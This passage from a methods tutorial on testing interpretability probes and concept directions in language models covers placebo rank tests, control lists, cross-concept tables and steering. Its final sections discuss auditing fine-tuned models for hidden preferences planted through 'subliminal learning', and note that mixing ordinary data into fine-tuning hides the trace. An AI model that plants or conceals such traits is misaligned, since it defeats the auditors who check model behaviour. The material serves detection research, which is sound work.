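A direction can also work on new data because it relies on something that accompanies the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show how far such correlated features can take a probe. They used an image classifier and 148 kinds of object, and for each kind they followed these steps:

1. They trained a probe to separate 50 images that contain the object, such as a horse, from 50 that don't.
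2. They ran the probe on further images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly labelled "horse".
3. They trained a second probe with those 50 mistakes as its positive examples, so it never saw a horse.
4. They tested both probes on new images with and without horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time, and the probes trained without examples of the object were right 74% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the probes trained without the object achieved about three quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the related concepts "sink" and "toilet".

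Some of this similarity comes from the procedure. The first probe selects the second probe's examples by choosing images that lie far along its own direction, so the second direction will tend to resemble the first and may inherit some real information about horses. The experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without any examples of the target, but it doesn't measure exactly how much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from correlated features.

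For France, the corresponding mistakes would be sentences about Quebec, wine or Belgium. Templates keep such topics out of the text, but fame, the French language and the length of the name remain, even if some controls are left out.

### Placebo targets and the rank test

The second test treats each control as the target in turn. The researcher computes a Japan direction from Japan and the other countries, scores it the same way as the France direction, and repeats this for Peru, Kenya and the rest. This shows whether the analysis would produce the same result for any country. The test needs no new prompts because the activations for all 41 countries are already saved.

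Suppose $z$ is the target's distance from its controls in standard deviations. A $z$ of 6 for France is unremarkable if Japan has a $z$ of 7 and the median country has 5.8.

Golbari and colleagues give a formula that turns such a ranking into a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls that score at least as high as the target}\}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

If nothing distinguishes the target from the controls, the target is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Among 41 countries, France would have a 1/41 chance of coming first and a 4/41 chance of coming in the top four. The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself, so $p$ can never be zero, and the number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be.

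| Controls | Smallest possible p | Controls that may match or beat France at p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | Not achievable |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.024 | 1 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 4 |
| 192 | 0.005 | 8 |

Golbari and colleagues apply the formula differently. They select a brain region for the target, then compare the target's score there with the scores of baseline concepts. They told a language model to choose only baseline concepts distinct from the target. They compute the scores on data they didn't use to select the region, but the baseline concepts are still at a disadvantage because nobody selected a region for them. This is a reasonable test of whether the region is selective for its target.

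The same procedure applied to countries would compare France and Japan on the France direction, where France nearly always scores higher. Peru would just as easily score higher than other countries on the Peru direction, so finding out whether France is unusual requires a separate direction for each country.

The formula also applies to one target at a time. Golbari and colleagues ran 260 tests for each of five measures, and between 47 and 173 tests per measure reached $p \le 0.05$. If no region had preferred its target, about 13 per measure would have reached that threshold by chance. A researcher who tests all 193 countries can expect nine or ten to reach it even if none is special.

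### What a middling rank means

If France ranks twentieth out of 41, the direction may still be good, because the model might represent every country distinctly, with France about as distinct as the others. In that case, the placebo test contradicts only the claim that France is special.

To test whether the model distinguishes France at all, a researcher can use mixed targets instead. For each of the 25 templates, a program picks one of the 41 countries at random, and the resulting 25 prompts form one mixed target. The direction from 20 of these prompts should not work on the other five, since the prompts are mostly about different countries. With 99 mixed targets, the same formula gives a p-value for France. This test is easy to pass, because the model only has to react consistently to the word "France", even if only to its spelling.

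### Why countries are not interchangeable

The rank test assumes that, if there were no real effect, France would be as likely as any control to get a given rank. But researchers don't choose their target at random. France is famous and has a short, common name, so it would rank high on any measure that increases with fame. A $p$ of 0.024 would then correctly describe its rank but wouldn't be the probability of getting that rank by chance.

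The makeup of the list has a similar effect. If half of the listed countries are European and few are Asian, the subtraction removes half of "Europe" from France's direction but only a little of "Asia" from Japan's. Japan's direction will therefore tend to be longer, and Japan will tend to rank above France on a measure that depends on length.

Ranking France only among countries whose names are about as frequent makes the comparison fairer, but with ten matched countries, $p$ can't fall below 0.091. An alternative is to keep all the countries, fit a line that predicts each country's score from the logarithm of its name's frequency, and rank the countries by how far they lie above the line. This corrects only for frequency, and only if the relationship between score and log frequency is roughly linear.

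The procedure should at least treat every country identically. When Japan is the placebo target, its controls should include France, just as France's controls include Japan. Choosing a layer or template because it worked well for France would give France an unfair advantage.

### Descriptions without the name

The third test uses prompts that describe each country without naming it. If a direction computed from names also gives a high score to "the country that borders both Spain and Belgium", it can't depend only on the spelling of "France". The controls need descriptions of the same form, such as "the country that borders both Chile and Ecuador" for Peru.

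Wu, Zhao and Chen built their directions from both names and descriptions. For Paris, for example, they combined sentences that name the city with others such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands", in both Chinese and English. This makes the direction less dependent on one word, but it doesn't isolate how much the name contributes. They mention that leaving the name out entirely would strengthen the test. The clearest test is to compute the direction from names and try it on descriptions, or the reverse.

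Descriptions raise a separate problem because they can contain words associated with the target. In "the country whose capital is Paris", the word "Paris" may evoke France whether or not the model works out which country the phrase describes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, faced this problem with analogies. They used pairs of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other rebuilds the activation from the description. For an analogy such as "Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq", they took the activation for Greece, subtracted the one for Athens and added the one for Baghdad. They then checked whether the description of the result mentioned Iraq.

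At the word's own token, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer, depending on the model. But the third word alone may evoke the answer, as Baghdad may evoke Iraq. To control for this, the model also described the activation for each third word by itself, and analogies were dropped if any of these descriptions mentioned the answer. The hit rate on the remaining analogies was still 77 to 82%, so association explains little of the result at that token.

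The result was different at a later token, the marker that opens the assistant's turn. There, the same filtering reduced the hit rate from 73.5% to 39.8% for Gemma 3 12B, but only from 92.9% to 88.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some of Gemma's drop may be because the analogies that survive the filter are harder. Still, the size of the problem depends on the model and the token, so a researcher should run the check at the token that supplies the activations used in the main analysis.

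For France, the equivalent check is to score "Tell me about Paris" on the France direction. If it scores as high as "the country whose capital is Paris", the description adds nothing beyond the association with Paris. Descriptions based on borders avoid naming the capital, although "Belgium" may still activate some features related to France. Before interpreting a low score, the researcher should also ask the subject model to name the country, because a model that can't identify France from the description wouldn't be expected to represent it.

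Changing the language also separates meaning from spelling. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, did this with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, in every layer. They recorded the expert in each layer to which the model most often sent Chinese words about religion, then pushed the model towards those experts while it continued English prompts. English religion words became 7.1 times as probable as when the model was pushed towards randomly chosen experts. The Chinese and English words share no tokens, so repetition of the same tokens can't explain the effect. For countries, a researcher could compute the direction from Chinese prompts and test it on English ones. French would be a poor choice because "France" is spelled the same in both languages.

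### Every direction against every concept

The fourth test uses a table with a row for each direction and a column for each concept. With 41 countries, the table has 1,681 cells, each containing the average score of the column country's prompts on the row country's direction. The diagonal cells, where direction and country match, should stand out from the rest of their row and column.

The row for France shows what else the France direction responds to. High scores on prompts about other European countries mean that the subtraction left much of "Europe" in the direction. The column for France shows how other directions respond to France prompts. If most of them score France prompts highly, a high score from the France direction isn't unusual.

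The experiments by Athmaram and colleagues show why both readings are necessary. They pushed the model towards the experts for each of nine concepts and measured how the log odds of words for all nine changed. Pushing towards religion raised religion words by 2.59. Pushing towards nature raised religion words by 1.67 and lowered nature words by 0.40. Pushing towards law raised law words by 0.55, which would look like a success if the researchers had measured only law words. But it also raised religion words by 0.70, so religion words evidently rise easily whichever concept is the target.

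Blasi Núñez and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 fine-tuned versions of each model, with every version trained to conceal a different secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each version's and had the difference described in words. For most versions, the descriptions mentioned its secret word far more often than descriptions of the other versions did. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". With Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for versions with some other secret, so its high hit rate on the correct version is weak evidence that the descriptions detected the secret.

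A simple correction removes the average of each row and column. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of concept $j$ on direction $i$, the adjusted score is

$$r_{ij} = s_{ij} - \bar s_{i\cdot} - \bar s_{\cdot j} + \bar s$$

where $\bar s_{i\cdot}$ is the average of row $i$, $\bar s_{\cdot j}$ the average of column $j$ and $\bar s$ the average of the whole table. A concept that scores high on every direction then no longer stands out.

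The table is informative only if the scores come from templates that weren't used to compute the directions. Otherwise, each diagonal cell will be positive after this correction, even with random vectors, because a country's deviation from the average has a positive dot product with itself.

### A single partner is a weak control

Wu, Zhao and Chen used a much smaller version of the table, with 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo or piano and dinosaur. Paris, for example, passed if adding the Paris direction made Paris words more likely relative to Tokyo words, adding the Tokyo direction did the reverse, and adding random directions did neither.

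This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the activations favours Paris words. But a direction for France, or even for Europe in general, could still pass, because the Paris words include "France" and "French" and Tokyo isn't in Europe. A full table with Lyon, Rome and Berlin would be a stricter test.

The main finding of their audit concerns a common measurement procedure, under which steering appeared to work better as models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The procedure steers with the raw difference in means, uses the same multiplier and relative layer for every model, and measures the probability of the first token. But the raw direction was between 12% and 27% as long as a typical activation, depending on the model, so the intervention's relative strength differed between models.

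Wu, Zhao and Chen then scaled each intervention to the model's typical activation length and used other concepts to choose the layer and strength. The steering effect no longer clearly grew with size, but it remained statistically significant at every size, and between 71% and 100% of the concepts passed the three checks.

The estimated slope was still 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The paper acknowledges that five models and 24 concepts are too few to show that size makes no difference. The lesson for a France direction is to scale the directions of all countries to the same length before comparing how well they steer.

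### A second, independently generated list

The fifth test repeats the analysis with a new control set. A model from another developer writes the list in response to a differently worded prompt, and the researcher cleans it by the same rules. This rules out a result that depends on the quirks of one list.

The two directions won't agree perfectly even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the lists have $m$ controls each and no entry in common, and all concept-specific parts are equally long and at right angles. The cosine between the two directions is then

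$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/m} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The expected cosine between the vectors from two control lists is 0.91 for lists of ten, 0.95 for twenty and 0.98 for forty. A much lower value suggests that the lists differ systematically, such as in their share of European countries. Shared entries raise the expected cosine, for example from 0.95 to 0.98 when two lists of twenty have half their entries in common.

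A high cosine shows that the direction is reproducible, but not that it is specific to France. In the invented example with France at (4, 2, 1), any two lists of unrelated words that average zero give the same direction, although the France-only part makes up less than 5% of its squared length. Two generators may also favour the same famous countries, as Parikh's census of one-word answers suggests. For countries, a random draw from the official list is therefore a better second list than another generated one.

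The conclusions matter more than the cosine, so the researcher should also repeat the other tests with the second list. Athmaram and colleagues similarly used a second list of words to measure their effects. For religion, the effect was larger on the second list than on the first, at 12.4 times the level with random experts. For money, it was 3.6 times that level on the first list and absent on the second. With the first list alone, they would have reported success for both concepts. They suggest that money words are already common in neutral text and so have little room to rise.

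### Finding a preference planted by fine-tuning

These comparisons can also help to check whether someone has given a model a hidden preference. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset. Suppose an auditor suspects that a fine-tuned model favours France and has access to the original. With a prime for activations after fine-tuning, the change in the France difference is

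$$D_F = (a'_F - \bar a'_K) - (a_F - \bar a_K) = (a'_F - a_F) - (\bar a'_K - \bar a_K)$$

In the second form, subtracting the average change in the controls removes any effect that fine-tuning had equally on all country prompts, such as a change in writing style. The auditor can compute the same quantity for every control and rank the resulting vectors by length. Countries are more nearly interchangeable here than in a single model, because France's fame and the length of its name are the same before and after fine-tuning. These properties could still matter, for example if fine-tuning changes the representations of famous countries more than those of obscure ones.

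This ranking works only if the auditor suspected France beforehand. Among 193 countries, one always changes most, even if the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with countries. An auditor who didn't suspect a particular country needs other fine-tuned models for comparison.

In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) studied preferences that are especially hard to find. For example, they instructed a model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. Earlier research had found that such students acquire the preference, although the training data contain no mention of it.

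To measure the effect, they computed a cat direction in the original model, which also processes images, by subtracting its average activation on pictures of other animals from its average on pictures of cats. They then checked whether the student's activations on 160 unrelated pictures had moved along this direction. In 53 of 56 students, the activations had moved towards the student's own trait. The shift was small for animals and colours, at 5.4% of the distance between the trait and the other members of its category.

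But it didn't specifically reveal a preference. Students of models told to hate owls, or just to think about them, shifted towards owls about as much as students of models told to love them. Similarly, a large $D_F$ could mean that the fine-tuned model favours France, dislikes it or was trained on a lot of text about it. To tell which, the auditor would have to test the model's behaviour, for instance by asking it to choose between countries.

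Amjith and colleagues also searched for the trait directly in the weights. For each of 12,688 English words, they computed a direction $\hat\tau_w$ by subtracting the average over the other words, and scaled it to length one. They then scored the word by

$$s(w) = \sum_m \lVert \hat\tau_w^{\top} \Delta W_m \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta W_m$ is the change that training made to the $m$-th weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. The score is high if the changes can push activations strongly along the word's direction. This requires no prompts to the student and no access to its training data. For 24 of 30 students, the trait came first among all the words, and it was in the top ten for every student. Most of the misses were cat students, for which "kitten" came first.

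Ranking words by score puts some word first for every student, even one without a planted trait. Amjith and colleagues therefore trained ten neutral students and standardised each word's score by how far it was above that word's average among them. Each student's highest standardised score perfectly separated the students with a trait from the neutral ones. The neutral students control for the effects of fine-tuning itself, which placebo countries can't do.

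An auditor can also start from activations without a list of candidates. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on numbers to love cats, translating this average into words gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about a cat coffee. An auditing agent given such results identified the general purpose of fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models.

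The method finds candidates, which the auditor can then test against controls. For example, if the average difference translates into "France" and "Paris", the auditor can check whether the model changed more for France than for Germany and Italy, or whether it was just trained on more text about Europe in general.

However, the models in this study had learned from narrow datasets whose examples all had something in common. Mixing ordinary training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. A preference for France planted among large amounts of other data could therefore be much harder to find, and a small $D_F$ wouldn't show that the model lacks it.
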